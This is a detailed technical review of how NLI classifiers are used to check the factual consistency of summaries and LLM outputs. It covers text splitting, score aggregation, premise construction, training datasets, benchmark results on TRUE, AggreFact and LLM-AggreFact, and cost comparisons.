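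### What splitting repairs

Laban and colleagues measured the effect of splitting by varying the size of the pieces and keeping everything else the same. The table shows average balanced accuracy on the six datasets. "Max-mean" is the rule SummaC-ZS uses to combine scores, and "learned" is the rule SummaC-Conv uses. They did not run the learned rule on undivided sources.

| Source pieces | Summary pieces | MNLI, max-mean | MNLI, learned | MNLI and VitaminC, max-mean | MNLI and VitaminC, learned |
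|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 56.4% | | 72.1% | |
| Whole | Sentence | 57.4% | | 73.1% | |
| Paragraph | Whole | 59.8% | 61.8% | 69.8% | 71.2% |
| Paragraph | Sentence | 65.2% | 64.7% | 72.6% | 74.3% |
| Two sentences | Whole | 64.0% | 63.8% | 69.7% | 71.3% |
| Two sentences | Sentence | 71.2% | 73.5% | 72.5% | 74.7% |
| Sentence | Whole | 58.7% | 61.1% | 68.4% | 69.4% |
| Sentence | Sentence | 70.3% | 73.0% | 72.1% | 74.4% |

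With the MNLI classifier and the max-mean rule, splitting only the summary adds one point and splitting only the source adds about two. Splitting both adds 14. The two steps depend on each other, because a single source sentence will rarely entail a whole summary. (The main comparison in the same study lists 61.3% for MNLI on whole documents, but that figure belongs to a different RoBERTa classifier, so 56.4% is the right starting point.)

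The classifier trained on MNLI and VitaminC scores 72.1% whether it gets whole texts or sentence pairs. Splitting therefore fixes a weakness of MNLI training that other data can apparently fix too. When both texts are split into sentences, adding VitaminC raises the max-mean score by less than two points.

The difference on whole texts may not be due entirely to VitaminC, because the MNLI classifier was a large RoBERTa and the other was ALBERT, a different successor to BERT. A separate comparison of training sets on sentence pairs also mixed architectures. Among the larger models, max-mean accuracy was 66.6% with SNLI, 70.9% with MNLI, 71.1% with VitaminC alone and 72.1% with MNLI and VitaminC. Among the smaller models, the classifier trained on both scored 67.9% and the one trained on MNLI scored 69.5%, but these two also had different architectures.

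A later study got higher scores with a different pretrained model. In *Explainable Hallucination through Natural Language Inference Mapping*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied the max-mean rule to a large DeBERTa trained on MNLI alone. Its balanced accuracy averages 74.1% on five of the six datasets (the paper prints 74.4%), compared with 70.7% for SummaC-ZS. Since the rule is the same, the gain must come from the classifier, even though it was not trained on VitaminC.

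Their method, HaluMap, then corrects the grid for source sentences that get odd scores against almost anything. In an article about the Germanwings crash, for instance, a psychologist's remark about people who turn rage on themselves appeared to contradict many other sentences in the same article. HaluMap compares the source with itself and subtracts each source sentence's average score from its row of the grid:

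$$\tilde{E}_{mn} = E_{mn} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} E^{\text{self}}_{mk}$$

$E_{mn}$ is the entailment score between source sentence $m$ and summary sentence $n$, and $E^{\text{self}}_{mk}$ is the score between source sentences $m$ and $k$. The correction raised the average to 75.8%, a gain of less than two points, but requires $M^2$ extra comparisons for a source of $M$ sentences. HaluMap's advantage over SummaC-ZS shrinks on LLM-AggreFact, a collection that includes search answers and other text from large language models. HaluMap scored 67.8% there without the correction and 69.6% with it, while SummaC-ZS scored 67.9%.

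Classifiers trained on additional data still need the source to be split when it exceeds their input limit. Schuster and colleagues trained a version of T5 on five datasets, including MNLI and VitaminC, and tested it on DocNLI, which has document-length premises. With short hypotheses, its accuracy held up on premises much longer than those in its training data but fell sharply near the limit of 512 tokens, beyond which text is lost. On examples over the limit, splitting raised F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed entailments against false ones) from 0.21 to 0.41.

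### Taking the mean or the minimum

Averaging the sentence scores in a summary can hide an error. A stricter rule gives the summary the score of its worst sentence. The invented scores below show the advantages and disadvantages of each rule.

| Summary | Best score of each sentence | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one sentence is fabricated | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
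| B: all supported, loosely paraphrased | 0.70, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| C: all supported, but one sentence combines facts from two places | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.10 |

The mean of the sentence scores ranks the fabricated summary A above the correct summary B. The minimum ranks A last, but it also penalises C because the classifier wrongly gave a supported sentence a low score.

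Both problems grow with the length of the summary. If 14 sentences score 0.95 and a fabricated fifteenth scores zero, the mean is still 0.89. If each supported sentence has an independent 5% chance of a wrongly low score, the chance that a fully supported summary contains at least one such score is 14% with three sentences and 54% with 15.

The mean has usually worked better than the minimum. Replacing it with the minimum lowered SummaC-ZS from 72.1% to 68.8% and HaluMap from 75.8% to 62.9%. Schuster and colleagues found the minimum better by about 0.2 points, but only after they had improved the premises by combining the most supportive and most contradictory source sentences. A better premise should produce fewer wrongly low scores, which would make the minimum less risky. The scores of individual sentences are more useful for finding errors than the mean or the minimum.

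### Facts that no single sentence contains

Cases like Summary C are common. In *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024) used word overlap to estimate how many source sentences contribute to each summary sentence. Depending on the dataset, 18% to 48% of summary sentences drew on more than one. In at least half of these cases, the source sentences did not fit within a window of five sentences. In 64% of the cases from government reports and 71% of those from chemistry papers, they were spread over 15 sentences or more, so a paragraph would often be too small to contain them as well.

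Yang and Huang (2026), in *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System*, give a minimal example of the effect. The hypothesis is that the capital of Country A is City A:

| Premise | Entailment score |
|---|---|
| City A is a capital city. | 0.030 |
| City A is a city of Country A. | 0.117 |
| Both sentences together | 0.632 |

The max-mean rule would use 0.117 and probably flag a supported statement. No aggregation rule can recover the 0.632, because the classifier never receives the two sentences together.

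A related problem is that a long summary sentence can combine supported and unsupported claims. One generated sentence about Lufthansa mentioned a new legal challenge to a pilots' strike, which the article supported, and the cancellation of more than 1,000 flights, which it did not. No source sentence scored above 0.61 for the full statement. When the two halves were scored as separate hypotheses, the supported half reached 7.81 and the unsupported half 1.74. Zhang and colleagues report these scores rescaled for readability, so they are not probabilities.

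Splitting can also remove the information needed to interpret a pronoun. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, a 2021 survey, notes that reasoning over longer texts requires coreference resolution, or working out which words refer to the same person or thing. Suppose a source reads "The duchess visited the school on Monday. She is due to give birth in April." The second sentence alone does not show whether the duchess or the head teacher is expecting a baby. A strict classifier would reject both claims, and a lenient one would accept both. Zhang and colleagues found that all the methods they examined gave rather high entailment scores to summary sentences with reference errors, although they had few examples.

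### False matches in long sources

A longer source gives an unsupported sentence more chances to find an accidental match, because adding source sentences can raise the maximum but never lower it. If each irrelevant source sentence has an independent probability $q$ of wrongly scoring above the threshold, the chance of at least one false match among $M$ sentences is

$$1 - (1 - q)^M$$

If $q$ is 0.5%, the chance is 15% for a news article of 33 sentences and 79% for a television script of 309 lines. Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide to how quickly the problem can grow.

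Zhang and colleagues inspected unfaithful sentences that had scored close to 1 and found that most shared nearly all their words with a source sentence, differing only in a few words or in word order. Including the contradiction probability helps less than one might expect. *FENICE* (2024), which checks short claims extracted from a summary, scores each claim against each source sentence by subtracting the contradiction probability from the entailment probability, but it keeps only the score of the best-matching sentence. If one source sentence appears to support a claim at 0.9 and another contradicts it at 0.95, the contradiction does not affect the claim's final score.

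Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six checkers, including both versions of SummaC, on science-fiction stories, court judgments and sets of computer-science papers. For each summary sentence, they retrieved the most similar source sentences and some of their neighbours, and kept the highest score. They then averaged these scores over the summary. All six checkers became less reliable on claims that resembled many parts of the source. This fits the false-match explanation, but such claims may also be harder to check because they compress more information.

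In another test, GPT-4o rewrote the summaries in seven ways meant to preserve the meaning, such as simplifying them or using logically equivalent negations. A good checker's scores should barely change. SummaC's changed moderately, mostly after negation or further compression. Using more of the surrounding text made the checkers more stable in some domains, but none was stable in every domain. A checker that was consistently wrong could still pass this test, since it measures only stability.

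### Building a better premise

Several methods are designed to give the classifier enough context without giving it the whole source. Schuster and colleagues' method, SeNtLI, uses NLI scores to find evidence. It scores every source sentence, then runs the classifier again on a premise made of the $K$ sentences with the highest entailment scores and the $K$ with the highest contradiction scores. It does this twice, once with the supporting sentences first and once with the contradicting ones first, and averages the results to reduce the effect of sentence order. Unlike taking the maximum score, this lets the classifier weigh apparent support against apparent contradiction.

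The contracts in ContractNLI average 80 sentences and about 2,400 tokens. On this dataset, SeNtLI's average F1 for entailment and contradiction was 0.415 when the strongest single sentence decided the answer. Adding a second pass raised it to 0.511 with $K = 1$ and 0.528 with $K = 5$. Without the second pass, training on MNLI alone gave 0.406, so the four extra datasets added very little on contracts.

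The extra data mattered much more in a test on Wikipedia. Schuster and colleagues altered one sentence in the introduction of an English article, then tried to find the altered sentence by comparing the introduction with versions in ten other languages, translated into English. Across 824 cases, the classifier trained on MNLI alone ranked the altered sentence first 35.3% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the one trained on all five datasets and 17.1% for random guessing. However, the alterations came from VitaminC's test set, so the classifier trained on all five datasets had already been trained on the same kind of edit.

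A fixed number of sentences will be too many for some statements and too few for others. Zhang and colleagues' method, InFusE, lets the number vary:

1. Score each source sentence against the summary sentence in both directions and add the two entailment probabilities. The reverse direction helps to find a source sentence that supports only part of the summary sentence.
2. Rank the source sentences by this total.
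3. Add them to the premise one at a time, running the classifier after each addition.
4. Stop when the neutral probability no longer falls, and use the entailment probability from just before that point.

A variant first splits each summary sentence into shorter ones and takes the lowest score. Zhang and colleagues ran all the methods below with the same ALBERT classifier, trained on MNLI and VitaminC, so the results mainly reflect the choice of premise. The "whole source" method cuts the source into chunks that fit the classifier and averages their scores. The figures are ROC AUC values.

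| Summaries of | Average source length in tokens | Whole source | SummaC-ZS | SeNtLI | InFusE | InFusE, split sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC articles (XSum) | 361 | 0.728 | 0.703 | 0.736 | 0.734 | 0.732 |
| News (CNN/Daily Mail) | 519 | 0.644 | 0.745 | 0.758 | 0.762 | 0.733 |
| Several news articles | 669 | 0.448 | 0.502 | 0.466 | 0.532 | 0.494 |
| Meetings | 1,139 | 0.371 | 0.482 | 0.476 | 0.522 | 0.532 |
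| Government reports | 2,008 | 0.792 | 0.794 | 0.797 | 0.805 | 0.801 |
| Scientific papers | 4,407 | 0.628 | 0.694 | 0.645 | 0.714 | 0.739 |
| Chemistry papers | 4,612 | 0.502 | 0.544 | 0.501 | 0.541 | 0.593 |

InFusE has a small lead over SummaC-ZS on nearly every task, but no choice of premise makes the classifier useful on meetings or on sets of news articles. Every method does well on the government reports, even though they are three times as long as the sets of news articles, so length alone does not explain the differences between tasks. The methods probably do well on the reports because the summaries copy long passages. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results on news sets to repetition across the articles, and those on meetings and chemistry to unfamiliar vocabulary and style. The last five tasks have only 563 summaries between them, so the sampling error on each figure is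 roughly 0.1 either way, and small differences between methods could be due to chance.

Lattimer, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents*, made the premises much larger instead. Their method, SCALE, divides the source into chunks of 512 tokens and prompts Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, to answer whether each chunk implies the generated sentence. Each chunk's score is the probability of "Yes" as opposed to "No", and the sentence receives the highest chunk score. They tested SCALE on ScreenEval, a set of summaries of 52 television scripts with an average script length of 6,073 tokens.

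| Method | What it compares with the summary sentence | ROC AUC | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeNtLI | Selected source sentences | 0.422 | 12,688 s |
| SummaC-Conv | Single source sentences | 0.509 | 1,153 s |
| SCALE, base model | Chunks of 512 tokens | 0.695 | 678 s |
| QAFactEval | Answers to questions | 0.735 | 12,132 s |
| SCALE, large model | Chunks of 512 tokens | 0.761 | 1,991 s |

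Both sentence-based methods did no better than chance. Dialogue is especially hard to split because a line such as "I told him yesterday" means little without the lines around it. SummaC-Conv is also at a disadvantage because its weights come from news articles, and a script with 309 lines produces much larger counts. SCALE's lead over QAFactEval is less certain because the dataset's statistics list only 168 consistent and 58 inconsistent sentences, which would make the sampling error about ±0.08.

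The comparison changes the model as well as the premise, but Lattimer and colleagues also tested the large SCALE model alone with different chunk sizes. Its ROC AUC rose steeply until the chunks reached about 1,000 tokens. By contrast, the MNLI classifier in Laban and colleagues' experiment fell from 71.2% with two-sentence premises to 65.2% with paragraphs. The best premise size therefore depends on the classifier, and large chunks are a poor choice for one trained only on MNLI.

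Even a large chunk cannot contain facts from opposite ends of a source or from separate documents. Yang and Huang address this in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a language model answers a question using documents found by a search. Their method cuts the documents into passages, links passages with similar meanings and merges linked passages into groups of up to 1,024 tokens. An NLI classifier scores the answer against each group, and the final score is an average weighted by each group's relevance to the answer.

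They tested this on questions that require facts from exactly two documents. In the hardest set, the wrong answers combined correct individual facts in the wrong way. Guessing would score 50%, and three small NLI classifiers scored between 50.2% and 54.7% by themselves and between 66.9% and 78.3% with the full method. Some of that gain comes from the relevance scores, but removing only the grouping step from the default system cut its accuracy from 82.7% to 63.1%. Grouping did not help TrueTeacher, a checker with 11 billion parameters, whose accuracy went from 81.1% to 80.2%. The method also did poorly when the source was a table of data, because similarity of meaning is a weak guide to which entries belong together.

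## Other training data, and how MNLI classifiers compare with newer checkers

Splitting the source makes the input suit an MNLI classifier. Researchers have also trained classifiers on examples that look more like the texts to be checked. On most tests, the resulting checkers beat classifiers trained on MNLI alone. It is harder to tell how much MNLI still contributes to these checkers, because few experiments leave it out.

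### What other datasets supply

ANLI, the set of examples written to fool trained classifiers, uses whole paragraphs, mostly from Wikipedia, as premises. VitaminC adds examples based on small factual edits. According to *TRUE*, annotators took a Wikipedia sentence from before and after a factual revision. They wrote one claim that the old version supports and the new one refutes, and another for which the reverse is true. The two versions share most of their words, so a classifier that relies on overlap will score a claim similarly against both and get one of them wrong.

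DocNLI has premises and hypotheses several sentences long. According to *FALSESUM* (Utama, Bambrick and colleagues, 2022), DocNLI's examples come from question-answering data and from news summaries in which a language model replaced words and sentences. DocNLI's makers combine a question and its answer into a statement. For example, "Who wrote *Emma*?" and the answer "Jane Austen" would become the hypothesis "Jane Austen wrote *Emma*", with the passage as the premise.

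AlignScore trains one model on examples from many tasks, including NLI, to judge how well one text supports another. TrueTeacher uses a large language model to label summaries generated by ordinary summarization systems, so the errors are ones those systems actually made, but some labels may be wrong.

Utama and colleagues' own dataset, Falsesum, imitates summarisers' mistakes more closely than FactCC's rules do:

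1. A program extracts the events in a news article and its human-written summary, along with the people and things involved.
2. It blanks out parts of a summary sentence.
3. A T5 model learns to restore the sentence by choosing from a shuffled list of the extracted pieces.
4. To produce errors, the program removes the correct pieces from the list. The model then fills the blanks with the wrong pieces of the article or, if instructed, with something new.

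In one example, "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" becomes "Many of the children face federal fraud charges". Utama and colleagues read 200 of the altered sentences and found that 86% of those meant to misuse the article's material were unsupported, as were 81% of those meant to add something new. The rest were true by accident, so their labels are wrong. Falsesum does have fewer artefacts than competing datasets. A RoBERTa classifier that saw only the hypothesis reached 69.4% accuracy on Falsesum, 78.5% on DocNLI and 82.2% on FactCC's rule-made data, where guessing would give 50% to 54% across the three.

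*MiniCheck* (2024) deals with claims that combine several facts, each of which may depend on more than one sentence of the source:

1. GPT-3.5 breaks a human-written claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. If the fact is that a bridge opened before a war, one sentence might date the bridge and the other the war.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences in its own words. The document supports the claim.
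4. GPT-4 writes the document again without one of the sentences. Unless the remaining facts fill the gap, the same claim is now unsupported.

A second procedure starts from real documents and deletes one sentence at a time. Together, the two procedures produced only 14,000 examples. Because the same claim appears both with documents that support it and with documents that don't, a classifier cannot learn the label from the claim alone.

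### One base model, several training sets

Utama and colleagues ran the most direct test of what these datasets add to MNLI. They trained the smaller version of RoBERTa on MNLI, then on MNLI plus 100,000 examples from each of four other datasets, and averaged five training runs per combination. SummEval is a set of human ratings of CNN/Daily Mail summaries. The column for Falke and colleagues' candidate summaries shows the share of articles for which a correct summary ranked first, and the other columns show balanced accuracy.

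| Training data | Article | FactCC | Falke | QAGS | SummEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Whole | 57.9% | 51.4% | 52.7% | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| MNLI | Split | 72.1% | 68.0% | 71.1% | 55.3% | 66.6% |
| MNLI and ANLI | Whole | 53.9% | 55.8% | 53.5% | 49.6% | 53.2% |
| MNLI and DocNLI | Whole | 58.1% | 53.6% | 57.1% | 52.6% | 55.4% |
| MNLI and FactCC | Whole | 73.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% | 60.0% | 68.7% |
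| MNLI and Falsesum | Whole | 83.5% | 72.9% | 75.1% | 65.2% | 74.2% |

(The paper prints 51.4% and 69.0% for two of the averages, which do not match the scores beside them.)

Falsesum adds more than 21 points to MNLI when the classifier reads whole articles. Splitting the articles adds 14 points with no new data, so Falsesum's advantage over an MNLI classifier that reads split articles is closer to eight points. Splitting is slower, though, because the classifier has to run once for each piece.

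ANLI and DocNLI hardly helped, although both have longer premises than MNLI. Utama and colleagues infer that length may not be the main problem, but the gain from splitting suggests that it matters a great deal. *MiniCheck* points out that most DocNLI examples are too long for small models. This may explain why DocNLI hardly helped, since a classifier limited to 512 tokens would have trained on premises with the evidence cut off.

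The successful datasets also had the advantage of sharing a source with most of the test data. Falsesum and FactCC's rule-made data both come from CNN/Daily Mail, as do all the test summaries except a quarter of those in QAGS. *TRUE* shows how much a shared source can matter. The original FactCC checker had a ROC AUC of 0.759 on SummEval but only 0.553 on DialFact, a set of claims from conversations.

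More realistic errors seem to weaken the overlap shortcut. On the FactCC test sentences that copied most from their articles, the classifier trained on MNLI and rule-made errors accepted nearly everything, so its balanced accuracy was near 50%. The one trained on MNLI and Falsesum did clearly better. The false sentences that misuse the article's own material also contributed the most to Falsesum. Leaving them out lowered the average by 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 points for the sentences that add something new.

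Every classifier in the table was trained on MNLI, so the experiment cannot isolate MNLI's effect. In a rough comparison, Kryściński and colleagues' BERT, trained on rule-made errors alone, scored 74.2% on the FactCC test set, and Utama and colleagues' RoBERTa, trained on MNLI as well, scored 73.9%. MNLI brought no visible benefit here, even with a stronger pretrained model. The comparison is rough because RoBERTa had only a tenth as many rule-made examples and its test set also included FactCC's development sentences.

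*MiniCheck* makes two more comparisons that hold the base model constant, using the ten datasets that then made up LLM-AggreFact. The large version of Flan-T5 averaged 61.4% after training on all 163,000 ANLI examples, and 74.7% after training on the 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 of the hardest ANLI examples. AlignScore, a large RoBERTa trained on 4.7 million examples, rose from 70.4% to 72.7% after further training on the 14,000 synthetic examples. A small dataset suited to the task can evidently improve a checker more than a large general one. Neither comparison includes a classifier trained on MNLI alone.

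### Entailment beyond summaries

The 11 datasets in *TRUE* cover summaries, chatbot replies, paraphrases and claims about Wikipedia. The best single checker was a T5 with 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned on ANLI. Its ROC AUC averaged 0.815 across nine of the datasets, leaving out VitaminC and FEVER because SummaC-ZS had trained on examples from both. SummaC-ZS averaged 0.814 and Q², which compares answers to questions, averaged 0.807. Averaging the three checkers' scores for each example raised the average ROC AUC to 0.860, so they must often make different mistakes.

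*TRUE* tests no entailment classifier trained on MNLI alone. Its only model fine-tuned just on MNLI is a DeBERTa that BERTScore uses to measure word similarity. Its T5 classifier wasn't trained entirely without MNLI, either. Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023) point out in *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness* that T5's pretraining included the GLUE tasks, one of which is MNLI.

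Training on ANLI barely improved Utama and colleagues' RoBERTa, so T5's success is probably due largely to its size. The smaller T5-Large, with the same ANLI training, averaged a ROC AUC of 0.768. Under the normal-curve model used earlier for sentence pairs, that corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 70% at the best threshold. Flan-T5 of the same size, also trained on ANLI, reached only 61.4% on LLM-AggreFact, but its threshold was fixed at 0.5 and the text was probably harder to judge.

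All three leading checkers did worse when the source was longer than 200 tokens, including SummaC-ZS, which splits its input. Length may not be the only cause, because the longest sources in *TRUE* come almost entirely from one task, summarisation. Sources in the summarisation datasets average 318 to 548 tokens, while those in the other datasets average fewer than 60. T5 still had a ROC AUC above 0.825 on sources of more than 500 tokens.

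Some apparent mistakes were faults in the test. The researchers behind *TRUE* read 80 examples that all three checkers had got wrong and found that 35 of them had the wrong label. So did 27 of 100 examples that only one or two of the checkers had missed, and 10 of 100 chosen at random. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels in each class is wrong, a perfect checker's ROC AUC is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) = 1 - \varepsilon$$

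If 10% of the labels were wrong, the highest possible score would be 0.90, not far above the combined checkers' 0.860. The errors cannot be spread evenly across the datasets, because the combined checkers scored 0.947 on FEVER, above that limit.

Other failures were genuine. In one, all three checkers accepted a generated reply that said "philately" is French, although the source said it is the English version of a French word.

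### Adapting a classifier to conversation

Chatbots often mix facts with remarks that need no support. In an example from Steen and colleagues, the source compares American pancakes to Scotch pancakes, and the reply is "yes, i love american pancakes, they are like scotch pancakes". Human annotators called the reply faithful, but an NLI classifier is likely to label it neutral because the source does not entail that the speaker loves pancakes.

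Steen and colleagues started from a large DeBERTa trained on five NLI datasets, including MNLI and ANLI, and made three changes:

1. They wrote a short list of phrases that should not affect the verdict and added one at random to each ANLI example without changing its label. They then trained the classifier further on the original and altered examples.
2. They subtracted the contradiction probability from the entailment probability.
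3. They ran the classifier 15 times, with different random parts of the network switched off, and averaged the results. This technique is called Monte Carlo dropout.

The table gives ROC AUC values for the three conversation datasets and the average over nine datasets.

| Classifier | DialFact | Q² replies | BEGIN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 0.777 | 0.727 | 0.826 | 0.815 |
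| DeBERTa, unchanged | 0.818 | 0.798 | 0.804 | 0.798 |
| DeBERTa, changes 2 and 3 | 0.912 | 0.863 | 0.809 | 0.821 |
| DeBERTa, all three changes | 0.925 | 0.894 | 0.793 | 0.832 |

The adapted DeBERTa beat a T5 about 30 times its size. Most of the improvement on conversations did not depend on the extra phrases, and subtracting the contradiction probability was the most effective single change. Suppose the classifier gives a harmless remark probabilities of 0.05 for entailment, 0.90 for neutral and 0.05 for contradiction, and a false statement 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. Both have the same entailment probability, but subtracting the contradiction probability gives scores of 0 and −0.85. Steen and colleagues found about 2,700 faithful texts with an entailment score near zero. The classifier had labelled almost all of them neutral, while nearly everything it labelled a contradiction was unfaithful.

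Merging neutral with contradiction is therefore much more costly in conversation than in Laban and colleagues' tests on summaries.

The extra phrases reduced the classifier's bias against personal remarks. In the Q² replies, the word "I" had almost no correlation with the human labels (−0.03), but its correlation was −0.40 with T5's scores, −0.32 with the unchanged DeBERTa's, and −0.19 with the fully adapted DeBERTa's. Results on BEGIN did not improve, probably because one of the two chatbots that produced its replies used more pronouns and also made more errors, so a bias against "I" helps on that dataset.

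### Errors from newer summarisers

Many standard test sets contain summaries from obsolete systems. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, combined nine of these test sets into a benchmark, AggreFact, and grouped the summaries by the type of system that produced them. The newest group contains summaries from BART, PEGASUS and T5, the strongest fine-tuned summarisers of the time. The table gives balanced accuracy on CNN/Daily Mail summaries, with a separate threshold for each dataset and group.

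| Checker | Oldest systems | Early transformers | Newest systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3% | 76.5% | 63.3% |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% |
| DAE | 69.7% | 67.9% | 59.4% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% |
| ChatGPT, prompted directly | 74.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% |

Every checker did worse on the newest summarisers than on the oldest, by about ten points on average. Old summarisers made obvious mistakes, such as repeating themselves, while newer ones tend to get a single detail wrong. About 70% of the CNN/Daily Mail test summaries come from the oldest summarisers, so an overall average mainly measures how well a checker finds errors that current summarisers no longer make.

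The order of the checkers in the last column is less certain, because only about 57 of the newest summaries contain errors. This makes each figure uncertain by about six points either way. The decline did not extend to XSum, where SummaC-Conv scored 67.5% on the oldest systems and 67.0% on the newest, and SummaC-ZS stayed between 51% and 57% for all three groups.

Tang and colleagues also found 100 summaries with opposite labels in two datasets. Almost all the conflicts were between FRANK and the XSum annotations by Maynez and colleagues. At least one label in each pair must be wrong or debatable, and a checker tested on both datasets would be marked wrong on one of them whichever answer it gave.

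### Current scores on text from large language models

LLM-AggreFact extends the idea to search answers, meeting summaries and long replies to experts' questions, mostly written by large language models. It later gained an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, so the table averages balanced accuracy over the original ten to keep old and new results comparable. The figures for MiniCheck-7B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B come from *HalluGuard* (2025), and the last three come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026).

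| Checker | Type | Average |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, as used in HaluMap | MNLI alone, split source | 67.8% |
| SummaC-ZS | MNLI and VitaminC, split source | 67.9% |
| AlignScore | Many tasks pooled | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | Synthetic errors and ANLI | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 (early 2024) | Prompted | 75.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Prompted | 76.7% |
| MiniCheck-7B | Purpose-trained | 76.8% |
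| Nimble-v4-max (2026) | Decision model | 78.4% |
| GauntletScore (2026) | Several models combined | 78.7% |
| Unnamed frontier model (2026) | Prompted, on a sample of claims | 78.7% |

The MNLI classifier is about 11 points behind the best systems, but the top score has risen only 3.4 points since GPT-4. In January 2026, *InFi-Check* still called MiniCheck the state of the art for yes-or-no fact-checking. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) also found MiniCheck level with large models. MiniCheck averaged 85.8 over 11 datasets, compared with 84.4 for OpenAI's o1 and 87.0 for o3-mini. These scores are much higher than the leaderboard's, so only the rankings can be compared.

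By November 2026, the top five places on the public leaderboard belonged to decision models, which answer a fixed question with a probability instead of writing text. Their scores are within one point of each other, and Hobbs and Hinson calculate a 95% interval about two points wide for their own system, so the order of the five means little. On ExpertQA, one of the ten datasets, GPT-4 scored 59.2% in 2024, and the six best published systems of 2026 score between 59.0% and 60.6%. Errors in the dataset's labels are a plausible reason that such different systems have all stopped near the same score.

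GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells, divides a claim into parts, asks several models questions about them and counts a contradiction only if two models agree. Its largest lead was on CNN/Daily Mail summaries, where it scored 76.5% and the next best system scored 70.1%. It caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models caught 21 on its own. GauntletScore was right and that model was wrong in 15 cases, eight of which depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time. So splitting the text can help even models far stronger than an MNLI classifier.

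Checkers with similar average scores can make different kinds of mistakes. Hobbs and Hinson report that the newest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% on a summarisation leaderboard in October 2026. The last two columns below show the measured rates applied to 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported.

| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Claims flagged | Flags that are real errors |
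|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model | 89.5% | 67.8% | 162 | 42% |
| Frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 262 | 30% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 235 | 33% |

The three have balanced accuracies between 78.7% and 80.0%. The decision model would suit an editor with little time to check false alarms, and the frontier model would suit one who must not miss an error. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which a decision model and a frontier model tied on the main measure but made different errors.

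Detectors score lower on FaithBench, a set of summaries by modern language models. This is partly a result of selection, since the summaries were chosen because popular detectors disagreed about them. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists balanced accuracies of 56.3% for GPT-4o, 52.9% for DeepSeek-V3 and 55.7% for HHEM-2.1-Open, a small purpose-trained checker. Xu and colleagues trained their own detectors on about 90,000 examples, many of them with errors that GPT-4o had inserted. The version that did best on FaithBench scored 57.7% there, although its accuracy was 87.8% on a test set built with the same kind of inserted errors. This gap illustrates a general risk of synthetic data, that a detector can become very good at finding artificial errors without learning to find natural ones.

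### What the extra accuracy costs

*MiniCheck* compares prices for checking all 13,000 claims then in LLM-AggreFact. For the smaller models, the price is the cost of renting the hardware.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6% | $4.75 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1% | $165 |

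GPT-4 cost over 400 times as much as MiniCheck for a gain of 0.6 points. SummaC-ZS was the most expensive of the three small checkers, although its classifier has the fewest parameters. It compares every sentence of the article with every sentence of the summary, so an article of 33 sentences and a summary of three require 99 comparisons, while a checker that reads the whole article needs one or a few. An MNLI classifier that depends on splitting the text this way has the same problem, so its small size is a poor guide to its running cost.

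The prices date from 2024, but the price gap is still large. Hobbs and Hinson describe a 2026 system called RAIM, which combines ten open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. On eight benchmarks, it cost roughly one sixty-fourth as much as a frontier model, and its balanced accuracy was about 2.9 points lower. Compact NLI classifiers are still used where speed matters. *Provenance* (2024) uses them to check answers based on retrieved documents and to trace an error to a particular passage.

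### NLI training as a starting point

An NLI classifier can also serve as the base for a specialised checker. In the 2025 SciHal competition, entrants had to decide whether the cited abstracts entailed a claim from an AI-written answer to a scientific question, contradicted it or were not enough to verify it. Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025, *From RAG to Reality*) took fourth place with a large DeBERTa that had been trained on five NLI datasets and then fine-tuned on the competition's data, which contained about 3,600 labelled claims. The scores are weighted F1, which is the average of the three labels' F1 scores weighted by how common each label is.

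| Method | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa, NLI training then fine-tuning | 0.58 |
| ModernBERT-large, NLI training then fine-tuning | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted with two examples per label | 0.45 |
| SciBERT, NLI training then fine-tuning | 0.35 |
| DeBERTa's original NLI probabilities plus a similarity score | 0.34 |

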